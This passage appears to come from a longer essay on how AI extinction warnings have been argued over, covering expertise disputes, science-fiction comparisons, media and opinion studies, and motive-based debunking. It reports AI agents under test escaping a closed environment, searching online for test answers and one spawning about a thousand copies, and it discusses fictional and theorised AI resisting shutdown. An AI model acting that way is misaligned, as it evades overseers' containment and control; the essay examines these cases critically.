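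Samuel gave a fuller argument to the journalist Gilbert Burck for *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*. Samuel said the program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no knowledge that a person couldn't have. He expected machines to one day rewrite their own rules and design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. People would need to understand intelligence even better to show them, so he thought people would stay in charge.

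Samuel allowed one apparent exception. Somebody might build a machine as complex as the brain, perhaps with artificial neurons whose connections grew stronger when they led to success, and it might act independently. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That estimate is wrong, because at those prices Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each come to about $10.5 billion.

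Modern AI developed from the approach Samuel treated as the unlikely exception. Engineers train large neural networks without first working out how thinking works, and often can't explain what a network has learned. This undermines his claim that control would grow with capability, because he expected both to come from better understanding.

For the next two decades, though, events seemed to support Samuel's view. He had called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in 1962. In 1981 he commented on an early paper by Wiener for the mathematician P. R. Masani.

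The earlier remark opens *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), an article for social scientists. In the later comments, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that the fears had proved largely unjustified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* likewise counts Wiener among the prophets whose predictions failed. That judgment is fair for Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment. His 1960 article, however, mostly describes what could go wrong under certain conditions and gives no dates, so twenty years without such failures neither refuted nor confirmed it.

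In a draft of the same comments, Samuel complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". His complaint resembles the boundary-work that protects autonomy, because it moves the blame from the technology to the people who misuse it. Wiener might not have objected much. Asked in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers could get the upper hand, he said the danger was real and was "essentially intellectual laziness".

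### Hawking, Musk and Gates

Half a century later, the most famous people warning about AI had never built an AI system. In October 2014, Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". That December, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and in January 2015 Bill Gates wrote that he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned.

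In 2015, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander collected some of the responses in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. *Popular Science* told its readers that "genuine A.I. researchers" weren't worried about superintelligence taking them by surprise. The article that carried Ng's Mars comparison described Musk and Hawking as people "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". The writer Ramez Naam wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the three men had worked substantially with AI.

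Naam's point was a good reason not to believe in the danger merely because Hawking did. Expertise in black holes doesn't help anyone predict how a learning system will behave. But Hawking, Musk and Gates were largely repeating other people's arguments. Musk and Gates, for example, had both publicly praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and their lack of credentials is not evidence against its reasoning.

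The most systematic study of this episode is Vassilis Galanos's *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019). Galanos, who studies the sociology of technology, calls such people "expanding experts" because they carry authority earned in one field into another where their knowledge is questionable. Galanos arranges their public statements from 2014 to 2018 chronologically and traces their influence on government policy documents in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Galanos found that AI experts were largely absent from these debates, and recommended bringing them into policymaking and studying the links between prestigious commentators and the new institutes that research future risks.

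If officials took a physicist's word on computing without hearing from computer scientists, they gathered advice badly, whether or not the physicist was right. But the order of events can't show how much the famous names influenced officials, who were also reacting to rapid progress in AI. AI experts also contributed to some prominent warnings. Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard textbook on AI, was one of Hawking's three co-authors on his May 2014 newspaper article.

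Alexander began his reply to the credentials objection by complaining that critics kept raising the standard. When he first took an interest in the subject, around 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed it. Once Gates, Hawking and Musk did, people said that no real expert agreed. He therefore listed AI researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence, including only senior professors and respected scientists in industry. Turing and Good are among the twelve names. The living researchers on the list included Russell, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

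The list refutes the claim that no real AI researcher took the subject seriously, but it is weaker evidence that researchers were alarmed, because Alexander included people who expected superintelligence soon as well as people who feared it. Of the ten living researchers, about seven speak of danger or loss of control in the passages he quotes. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. Showing what most researchers thought would take a survey. Alexander accused journalists of quoting the same few sceptics every time, but his list of believers is also selective.

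He didn't want readers to see two hostile camps, though. As he read them, the sceptics repeatedly argued that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning research would be idiotic. He agreed with both points, and said that the leading warners did too. So, at least in 2015, some of the people arguing over who counted as an expert disagreed less than the headlines implied.

### Hinton and Bengio

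The credentials objection became harder to make when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly about AI in 2023. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One of his reasons was that identical copies of a digital network can each learn from different data and then share everything they have learned, which people can't do.

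Yoshua Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer. In 2023 he shortened his estimate to between five and twenty years and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He later wrote that he had known the arguments about risk for years, and that wanting to feel good about his work had probably helped him ignore them.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both worked on AI, but critics could still ask whether building it qualifies anyone to predict what it will do to the world. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University who had trained with Bengio, objected in a June 2023 interview with VentureBeat to treating a few "hero scientists" as authorities. Others brought up Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Five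 years later, hospitals were still short of radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

Hinton's radiology forecast is evidence that judging what machines can do and predicting how people will respond are separate skills. He was right that networks would become good at reading scans but wrong about the effect on the profession, which depended on radiologists' other work, hospitals, regulators and the demand for scans. Someone can trust his judgement that machines may soon surpass people and still distrust his predictions of what people will do about it. LeCun's assurance that nobody would build an unsafe design is also a prediction about people, so someone can trust his technical judgement and still doubt this assurance.

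Galanos's question changed in the same way. In the 2019 study, Galanos wanted more AI experts in the debate. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos discusses Hinton's new role as a commentator on existential risk and proposes looking for people whom the debate has left out. The talk also shows that the meaning of "AI expert" has shifted over time. Researchers who programmed machines with explicit symbols and rules used to dismiss neural networks as advanced statistics, and people who worked on neural networks often avoided the label "AI", so a journalist looking for AI researchers then might have missed Hinton.

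### Which field owns the question

A warning about superintelligence is a hybrid question in Ballantyne's sense, and its parts call for different knowledge.

| Part of the question | Who knows something about it | What they can't settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Can engineers build machines that exceed people? | Machine learning researchers | When it will happen |
| Would such a machine resist control? | Safety researchers, and philosophers who study goals and rational choice | Whether real systems will behave as the theory assumes |
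| Would people notice the danger and stop? | Social scientists and historians of technology | How people would act in a situation with no precedent |
| How unlikely must a disaster be before people can ignore it? | Risk analysts and moral philosophers | How likely this disaster is |

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that well-qualified commentators on AI often neglect whether a risk is low enough to ignore. He holds that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose a country tolerates a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people. That averages 0.1 deaths a year. For an accident that would kill eight billion people, the annual chance would have to be no more than one in 80 billion to keep the average that low. A computer scientist who calls extinction "very unlikely"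 may therefore be right without having shown that it is unlikely enough to ignore.

However, nobody can estimate a chance as small as one in 80 billion for a machine that doesn't exist. Applied mechanically, the rule would also require people to worry about any story with a terrible enough ending. A sceptic can accept Price's principle and still ask for evidence that the danger is more than a story, and that evidence has to come from the other rows of the table.

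People on whom machine learning is used have another kind of knowledge about it. Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, examined who writes machine learning papers and found that researchers from underrepresented groups, such as women and Black and Hispanic researchers, were more likely than others to study the technology's effects on society. Such a researcher may have first-hand knowledge of a harm but count as an outsider in computer science. Tao and Varshney predict boundary-work over whether this experience counts as valid knowledge. The experience is plainly relevant to how institutions behave when their software hurts people, much as the Cumbrian farmers' knowledge was relevant to radioactive sheep. It is less directly relevant to superintelligence, which nobody has experienced.

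Some participants in the debate admit that it is outside their field. A psychologist writes "I stray into this territory" in the opening line of *Race Against the Machine*, a paper urging people to heed the warnings from Silicon Valley. For *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), editors put the question to five experts, including computer scientists and a philosopher.

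Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was an attempt to create a place to study the question. Tom Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom looked for polymaths willing to work without an established method. Bostrom had studied philosophy, mathematics, physics and computational neuroscience. His staff didn't have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic way. They were free to work on problems no department wanted, but specialists elsewhere had fewer chances to check their results. The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and closed in April 2024 after 19 years. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty, which is a complaint about bureaucracy and doesn't show that Oxford's philosophers rejected its ideas.

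By then AI safety had become a field with its own specialists. Worry about AI drew many of them to the field, so asking only them whether the danger is real would be a little like asking only phrenologists about phrenology. Asking only the people who build AI would be one-sided too, like asking only anatomists. In the Edinburgh dispute over phrenology, both sides could examine brains. Combe held that the cerebellum governed sexual activity and was larger in men, and Hamilton investigated and found the opposite. Researchers can also test parts of the case about superintelligence, such as whether today's systems try to avoid being switched off, but they can't yet examine a superintelligence.

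## The comparison with science fiction

Almost everybody has seen a superintelligent machine, but only in films. When someone warns about superintelligence, listeners often think first of a film, and some conclude that the warning is fiction too.

In May 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek tried to prevent that reaction in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article for the British newspaper *The Independent*. They began with the film *Transcendence*, which was then in cinemas. They wrote that it was "tempting to dismiss the notion of highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction", and that doing so might be humanity's worst mistake ever.

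The rest of the case made by Hawking and colleagues barely depends on the film. They pointed out that no physical law stops anyone from arranging particles to compute better than a human brain does. They cited Good's intelligence explosion and added that it might happen differently from the one in the film. They argued that if a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would reply "call us when you get here". Yet people were treating AI in more or less that way, they said, with little serious research on the dangers outside a few non-profit institutes.

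The four scientists used the film as a topical opening, but it also invited jokes. TechRadar began *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* by wondering whether Hawking had enjoyed the film, and joked in a picture caption that Cortana, a character in the *Halo* games, would never harm humanity. The scientists had mentioned Siri only as an example of recent progress.

### How the label works

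Calling a warning science fiction lets a critic reject it without discussing it. Spelled out in full, the reply goes like this:

1. The critic assigns the claim to a genre. Everybody knows that science fiction is made up, so the claim starts to look made up as well.
2. A film plot takes the place of the argument. Listeners picture the genre's most famous story, in which conscious robots turn on people and make war on them.
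3. The critic refutes the plot. Computers feel no hatred and nobody is building an army of metal skeletons, so there is nothing to worry about.

Comparing a warning to science fiction is a form of boundary-work, because it places the claim outside science without identifying a mistake in it. Critics often give no further argument and leave the audience to dismiss the claim. Nerlich (2023) recalls in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* that some British tabloids called the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk the "centre for Terminator studies" when three founders, including the astronomer Martin Rees, set it up at Cambridge in 2012. The centre also studied climate change, nuclear war and dangerous biotechnology.

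The comparison has some basis, though. *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a thesis on media coverage of AI, summarises the best-known plots. In the *Terminator* films, the US military's computer system Skynet becomes self-aware, its makers try to turn it off, and it sets out to exterminate humanity so that it can carry out its original programming. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the spaceship's computer, HAL, starts killing the crew after learning that two of them plan to disconnect it, which it says would jeopardise the mission. Both machines resist shutdown because it would stop them from doing their jobs, and Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts the same behaviour. People who warn about superintelligence overstate the difference when they insist that their argument is nothing like *The Terminator*.

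But the films add several things that the core argument doesn't need.

| In the films | In the core argument |
|---|---|
| The machine becomes self-aware | It has to pursue a goal competently, whether or not it is conscious |
| It decides that people are its enemies | It may have no attitude to people at all |
| It fights with humanoid robots | It could act through markets, persuasion or new weapons |
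| Heroes resist and have a chance of winning | People may not notice in time to resist |

Showing that everything on the left is absurd does not refute anything on the right. Hawking made the point about enemies himself; Nerlich quotes him as saying, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence."

Some critics who mention the films also address the argument behind the warnings. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun's 2019 article "Don't Fear the Terminator" disputes one of its premises, that intelligence brings a drive to dominate.

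Academic critics can also refute a science fiction plot instead of the actual argument. Grba (2025), an artist and researcher, argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* that science fiction, religious longing and commercial interests feed speculation about AI. Grba attributes to Bostrom the premise that any intelligent being will try to dominate, because natural selection made animals that way, and objects that software with a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate goal. Bostrom would agree, since control is only a sub-goal in his argument. Grba describes Russell's worry more accurately, as a fear of machines that pursue objectives too simply, without any will to power.

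### The sceptics' best version

A more serious objection is that stories can distort people's judgement even when they know the stories are invented. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Writers have been telling stories about machines turning on their makers for more than a century. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", is about artificial workers who rebel and destroy their masters. An AI catastrophe therefore feels familiar, and people may mistake that familiarity for probability. This is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unreliable because of what caused it.

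Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, gave a blunt version in September 2026, in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. Kaplan called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that exists mainly because films and the entertainment industry have bombarded people with it for years. He contrasted it with biological warfare and nuclear war, which he said people really understand. He couldn't rule it out, but he put it "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow". (*Persuasion*, the magazine Mounk founded, published an essay that week by Matt Lutz on why it was time to worry about AI.)

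Kaplan doesn't think AI is weak. Mounk introduced him as someone who has argued that artificial general intelligence may already exist. Kaplan also accepts that AI products can do a lot of damage and need proper testing, much as a toymaker has to check that children can't choke on a toy.

Hawking and Kaplan both compared AI to aliens but drew opposite conclusions. In Hawking's comparison the aliens have announced that they are coming, while in Kaplan's there is no sign that they exist. The two men therefore disagree about whether progress in AI is a sign that superintelligence is coming, and the number of films about aliens or robots is irrelevant to that question.

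Kaplan applied his view to a recent security incident in which AI agents under test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mounk said the agents were supposed to stay in a closed environment without internet access, but they got out, looked online for solutions to their test problems and coordinated with one another. Kaplan said the public pictured a thousand expert hackers escaping from a bottle, which he called "completely out of science fiction". He said the testers had deliberately turned off the safety controls, and one program had started about a thousand copies of itself to work on separate problems in parallel. He rejected the phrase "broke out" because, in his view, the test environment had failed, and he suspected the people who ran it of "incompetence and negligence".

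This correction is useful because it takes the villain out of the story, though the core argument never included one. A program that ends up where its makers didn't want it, because the answers are there, is a small example of what instrumental convergence predicts. A faulty test environment explains how the agents could get out, but it may not explain why they used the fault. Kaplan's charge of negligence also weakens LeCun's assurance that only extremely careless engineers would leave out the safeguards. Still, one badly run test with the safety controls off is very far from a threat to everyone alive.

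There is some evidence that imagining a future makes it feel nearer. In two experiments reported in *The As-If Machine* (2026), people who used an AI system to develop personal scenarios about distant policy risks felt that those risks were closer than did people who read an expert's scenario. The differences were 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, which are small to moderate by the usual convention. The scenarios changed attitudes less consistently. The experiments were about satellites and science funding, so they support the general idea that vividness matters but don't show that it has inflated anyone's fear of AI.

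Grba suggests another way that fiction might mislead people, experts more than the public. Several generations of scientists and engineers grew up reading Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and Grba argues that such stories can make certain ideas seem canonical whether or not they are valid. If so, researchers may be studying the dangers that novelists happened to write about and missing others. The field does owe at least one term to a science fiction writer, since Hawking and colleagues credit "singularity" to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist who also wrote science fiction.

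### Generalising from fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) is the best-known reply to the film comparison, and it also criticises his own side. He reports that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing people mentioned was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They would ask whether building a very clever AI hadn't "led to nuclear war" in *The Terminator*, treating the film as a historical case even though they didn't believe it.

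Yudkowsky argues that nobody should treat a story as a forecast, because its author has to entertain people. A forecaster can give several outcomes with a probability for each, or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in every detail. Writers also favour endings that make good drama. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

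Bostrom's remark complicates the argument from availability. Films have made a long war against robots easy to imagine but have done little to help people imagine a quick extinction with no fight, so someone who judged by films might overrate the first danger and underrate the second. A sceptic could reply that films also spread the broader idea that AI will turn on people, which makes every version of the warning easier to believe. Both effects are plausible, and the films alone don't show which is larger.

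The existence of a story is also very weak evidence about whether its events will happen. Writers would have invented murderous machines whether or not real ones were going to be dangerous. Nineteenth-century novelists wrote about voyages to the Moon and about time machines, and people have since travelled to the Moon but have not built a time machine.

Mounk mentioned one possible exception in passing. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, including science fiction about machines taking over, and some people argue that the models may pick up patterns of behaviour from those plots. If so, the stories would slightly raise the chance of the events they describe.

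Yudkowsky also explains why it is a mistake to begin a discussion by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix*. He measures how specific a claim is in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, so a story with ten such details is one possibility among 1,024. He treats the film's plot, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a 100-bit claim, and says it would need about 98 bits of evidence before it deserved separate consideration. The odds against it would then be only about four to one, and a few more bits would make it nearly certain. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering the plot, and people who start with the film have not supplied that evidence.

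A sceptic who refutes the scenario in *The Matrix* has ruled out only one of an enormous number of possibilities. Likewise, when someone warning about superintelligence tells a gripping story about a particular disaster, the story alone is not a reason to expect it.

Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. In a discussion about whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone mentioned a character in one of Vinge's novels who had such a link but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that he was using facts about a fictional character to defend a claim about the real world.

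### Science fiction in the news

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence held four workshops on stories about AI, attended by more than 150 experts. Their report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, covers mainly the English-speaking West. The participants thought that popular stories leaned towards extremes and machines with human bodies, partly because plots need conflict and films need actors. When it announced the report, the Royal Society noted that fictional AI in Japan is more often a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon.

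The Royal Society report also warns against exaggerating the danger. It argues that false fears could lead governments to regulate the wrong things and draw attention away from problems such as biased software. It calls the Terminator the "image of choice" for many British news outlets when they discuss AI safety. That may well be true, but the report gives no count and describes itself as a summary of discussions rather than a systematic review.

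Researchers who counted references to science fiction in news stories about AI found fewer than critics of the press might expect. Obozintsev sampled 64 stories, a random tenth of those about AI that three American newspapers and CNN ran from 2007 to 2017. Nine of the 64, or 14 per cent, mentioned a fictional AI. The sample included four mentions of *The Terminator*, typically in stories about autonomous weapons, and three of HAL. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 8 to 25 per cent.

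The German press seems similar. In *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022) used software to sort 4,968 news articles from 2018 to 2021 into 25 topics. The economic value of AI dominated the coverage.

Pictures matter separately from text, because a sober article can carry a photograph of a killer robot. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from six leading German newspapers and magazines. Robots made up 16 per cent of the things pictured in 2019 and 7 per cent in the year after ChatGPT came out. People made up about 45 per cent in both periods, usually because the picture showed someone from the article. Nearly all the robots in the later period looked human, but they appeared with only 8 per cent of the articles about generative AI, which produces text or images.

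Other studies disagree about how common robots are in images of AI. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues describe an automated analysis, by Zhai and others, of news images from the website AI Topics. Robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also describe a study by Kong that found people in 72 per cent of the *New York Times*'s images of AI and 85 per cent of *China Daily*'s. The samples come from different places and years, so each result may be right for its own sample.

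None of these counts separates articles about extinction, where the Terminator would be most likely to appear, from other articles. *Robots and Code*, a case study of German news articles, examines journalism about the dangers of AI and finds science-fiction imagery like that used earlier in stories about nanotechnology. But it covers only selected articles, so it can't show how common such imagery is. Both sides could therefore be right if references to films are rare in coverage of AI as a whole but common in coverage of warnings about extinction.

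### Films and public opinion

If films were the main source of public fear, people might be expected to mention them when describing AI. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for *Scary Robots* and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25 per cent mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*.

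Many respondents were still worried. When Cave and colleagues asked about the idea that AI might enable computers to become "more powerful than us", about 45 per cent were concerned and 7 per cent excited, while 30 per cent thought it likely and 16 per cent unlikely. Some respondents may have absorbed the idea from films without naming them, as the large number who mentioned robots suggests, but the survey can't show where the worry came from.

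Experiments are better suited to that question. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Participants read a definition of AI, and some also read a sentence about its benefits, a sentence warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", or both. Each person saw pictures of voice assistants, friendly robots or film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the robot from a Marvel film), or no picture at all. They then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score for support of AI, from 0 to 4.

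The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support for AI was lowest, at 2.22, among people who got both the warning and the film villains, compared with an average of 2.41 among those who read only the warning. If films made warnings look silly, the villains should have raised support. However, the effect was small, and the researchers measured support for AI, not how seriously people took the risk of extinction.

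The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested a related idea on 1,000 Americans and described the results on the site Good Authority. Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of scaring the public with images from films. Carpenter and Young asked some people about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. Before the questions about weapons, they asked half of the sample which science-fiction films and programmes they had seen. They asked the other half afterwards. Neither the name nor the reminder of films changed opinion overall. Only the people who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially after the reminder.

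Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues report similarly mixed results in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, based on a survey that followed the same Americans over time. Watching science fiction predicted changes in support for AI only under some conditions.

A whole story influences people much more than a label or a picture does, and it can change their attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. It didn't reduce their trust in politics, though many people would have expected it to. So a frightening film about AI may not simply make people more frightened of AI.

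Hearing about the risk directly may change people's views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among 89 people at a public event on the subject at Harvard, the average estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rose by 6 percentage points. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest kept them the same. Those who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. People who choose to attend such an event aren't typical, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

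Both fears, that films make people dismiss the warnings and that films make people accept them uncritically, remain largely untested. A direct test would give two groups the same argument about superintelligence, add a film reference for one group, and ask both how seriously they take the risk. Bingaman and colleagues came closest, but they used a one-sentence warning and asked a different question afterwards.

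### What warners have borrowed

People warning about AI used fiction long before *The Terminator*. Turing, for example, cited *Erewhon*. A familiar story gets attention and gives newcomers something to picture. The Royal Society recommends that researchers introduce more accurate accounts of AI by explaining what well-known films get wrong.

The name of the "killer robots" campaign didn't change public opinion, but Carpenter concludes that it does seem to affect how the media cover the campaign. The name also drew the charge of scaremongering, which sounded plausible even though the survey evidence was against it.

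Frightening stories may sometimes be useful. Some participants in the Royal Society workshops thought that fear of nuclear power had helped make safety part of the industry's culture. But the same report illustrates the risk of dramatic language for people who want to be taken seriously. In a discussion of exaggerated stories, it quotes what Hawking and his co-authors wrote about eradicating war, disease and poverty as an example of the "grand hopes" in popular portrayals of AI. Their article had begun by asking readers not to dismiss its subject as science fiction.

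Yudkowsky, who had warned against treating fiction as evidence, later included a long story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about an invented AI called Sable that escapes its makers and eventually wipes out humanity. The story describes one way AI might cause extinction, so it can answer people such as Andrew Ng, who said he couldn't see how that could happen. But it can't show that the outcome is likely. It also gives critics a plot to refute, and a reader who finds one episode far-fetched may reject the whole argument.

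## Explaining the warnings by the motives of those who give them

Someone who finds a warning far-fetched may wonder why intelligent people believe it. Critics have suggested that people who warn about superintelligence have reinvented religion, are too clever for their own good, have absorbed an ideology, or have something to sell. Each suggestion may be true of some of them. But people can believe a true thing for a bad reason, so their motives alone don't show whether the danger is real.

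### What a motive can show

Critics usually take that step with a debunking argument, as Kaplan did when he traced the fear of extinction to films. It goes like this:

1. People give the warning because of some cause, such as a wish for investment.
2. That cause would have led them to give it whether or not the danger was real.
3. The fact that they give it is therefore no evidence of danger.

A motive for giving a warning wouldn't always lead someone to give it if there were no danger, but critics often show that the motive exists and then assume that it would. Cancer specialists earn money by treating tumours, but patients don't conclude that their tumours are imaginary, because a biopsy would expose a doctor who made them up.

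Showing that a warning was motivated by self-interest can at most cancel its value as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a machine is dangerous, and then one of its engineers says that it is. If engineers say this in 60 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 20 per cent of cases where it isn't, the likelihood ratio is three to one, and the listener should raise the estimate to 25 per cent. Then the listener learns that the engineer's bonus depends on sounding alarmed, so the engineer would have said it 60 per cent of the time either way. The ratio is now one to one, and the estimate should return to 10 per cent. It shouldn't fall any lower, because the engineer's bias isn't evidence that the machine is safe.

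MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply from Yudkowsky's institute to a sceptical talk, uses an example about clowns to show that insulting people does not test their claims. An insult works equally well against a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, whereas a proof that the claim leads to 0 = 1 works only against the second. The writer C. S. Lewis called it "Bulverism" to assume that people are wrong and go straight on to explain how they came to be so silly.

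The motives of people who give warnings matter more when listeners have to take more of the warning on trust. Anyone can examine the claim that more resources make most goals easier to reach, regardless of who makes it, but a number given without reasoning is harder to assess. In September 2026, after a colleague's resignation had put extinction in the news, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) complained in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at the figure. Without the reasoning, listeners have only Hubinger's judgement to go on, so it is fair to ask what might have distorted it.

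### The warnings as religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared forecasts about AI with Jewish and Christian prophecy in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. In the prophecies, God overthrows a corrupt world, makes a perfect one and raises the righteous in purified bodies. Geraci found a similar pattern, with evolution or technological progress in the place of God, in popular books by Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expect people to escape death by moving their minds into machines.

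The comparison with apocalyptic prophecy suits Moravec and Kurzweil, who are optimists, better than it suits the bleakest warnings. Apocalyptic prophecies usually promise that some people will be saved, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Bostrom fits the comparison better than they do, because he also describes a good outcome, in which the happiness of future minds, measured in tears of joy, could fill the Earth's oceans every second.

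The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied believers directly. In 2016 she attended a conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. She told some of them that their search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded rather like talk about a deity, and they strongly denied it. She also read LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. About 84 per cent of the members who answered a 2016 survey question on religion held no religious views. In 2010 a member argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying it had harmed some readers. Other members said they had heard the same idea in Sunday school.

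Geraci and Singler claim that secular people reuse religious patterns, perhaps without noticing, and that these patterns influence what people feel and do. Singler warns that anyone who looks only at whether a prophecy comes true will miss what it reveals about the society that produced it. Neither Geraci's comparison nor Singler's fieldwork is an argument that the forecasts are false, so a critic who cites this research to show that AI risk is "just a religion" is adding a conclusion of their own.

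A better argument from religion relies on a track record. Many groups have predicted that the world was about to end or change completely, and nearly all of them were wrong. MIRI accepts this, and also that such believers often harmed themselves. The record is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the chance that a new prediction is right. But MIRI points out that many people had wrongly believed they could fly before the Wright brothers did, and anyone who concluded from this that the brothers would fail was wrong. Someone has to look at the engineering to know whether a new case belongs with the failures.

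### Cegłowski's talk

The sceptical talk that MIRI answered is still the best-known statement of the view that the problem lies with the people who believe the warnings. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave it at a conference in Zagreb, and Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text. It was circulating again in June 2026, when Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it, mostly by quoting its jokes about religion and Stephen Hawking's cat.

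Cegłowski separates two ways of judging a strange idea. The inside view examines the arguments, and the outside view looks at who is making them and how those people behave. He lays out Bostrom's case so carefully that MIRI praised him for it, and then starts with the inside view. These are five of the eleven inside arguments that MIRI counts.

| Cegłowski's argument | MIRI's reply |
|---|---|
| Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier, so a brilliant machine might not be able to control people | The machine could hire somebody over the internet, and people are easier than cats to persuade with words |
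| Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a "war" against emus in the 1930s | Repeated contests favour the cleverer side, as the history of rat control shows |
| His most brilliant roommate mostly played video games, so intelligence needn't bring ambition | Engineers might manage to build unambitious machines, but profit favours machines that do more |
| Nobody can become a great surgeon by operating on their own brain | Software can rewrite itself or make an improved copy |
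| People can't build a secure webcam, let alone a flawless moral code for a machine | True, so designers should avoid any plan that needs one |

The webcam argument supports the warnings at least as much as it undermines them, since people who can't build a secure webcam may not be able to build a safe superintelligence either. The example of the intelligent but unmotivated roommate is a better objection. Bostrom's argument depends on a machine that pursues its goal persistently, and humans, the most intelligent creatures we know, often don't. MIRI concedes that people aren't maximisers in this sense, and the rest of its reply is a prediction about what companies will want to build.

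Cegłowski then takes the outside view and asks, "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?" He answers that believers become grandiose, treat other people as pawns and give one another credit for outlandish ideas. He calls the belief "Religion 2.0", a way for committed atheists to have a God by imagining that they will build one. As he describes them, they imagine an all-powerful, all-knowing machine and say that time is short and that they need money.

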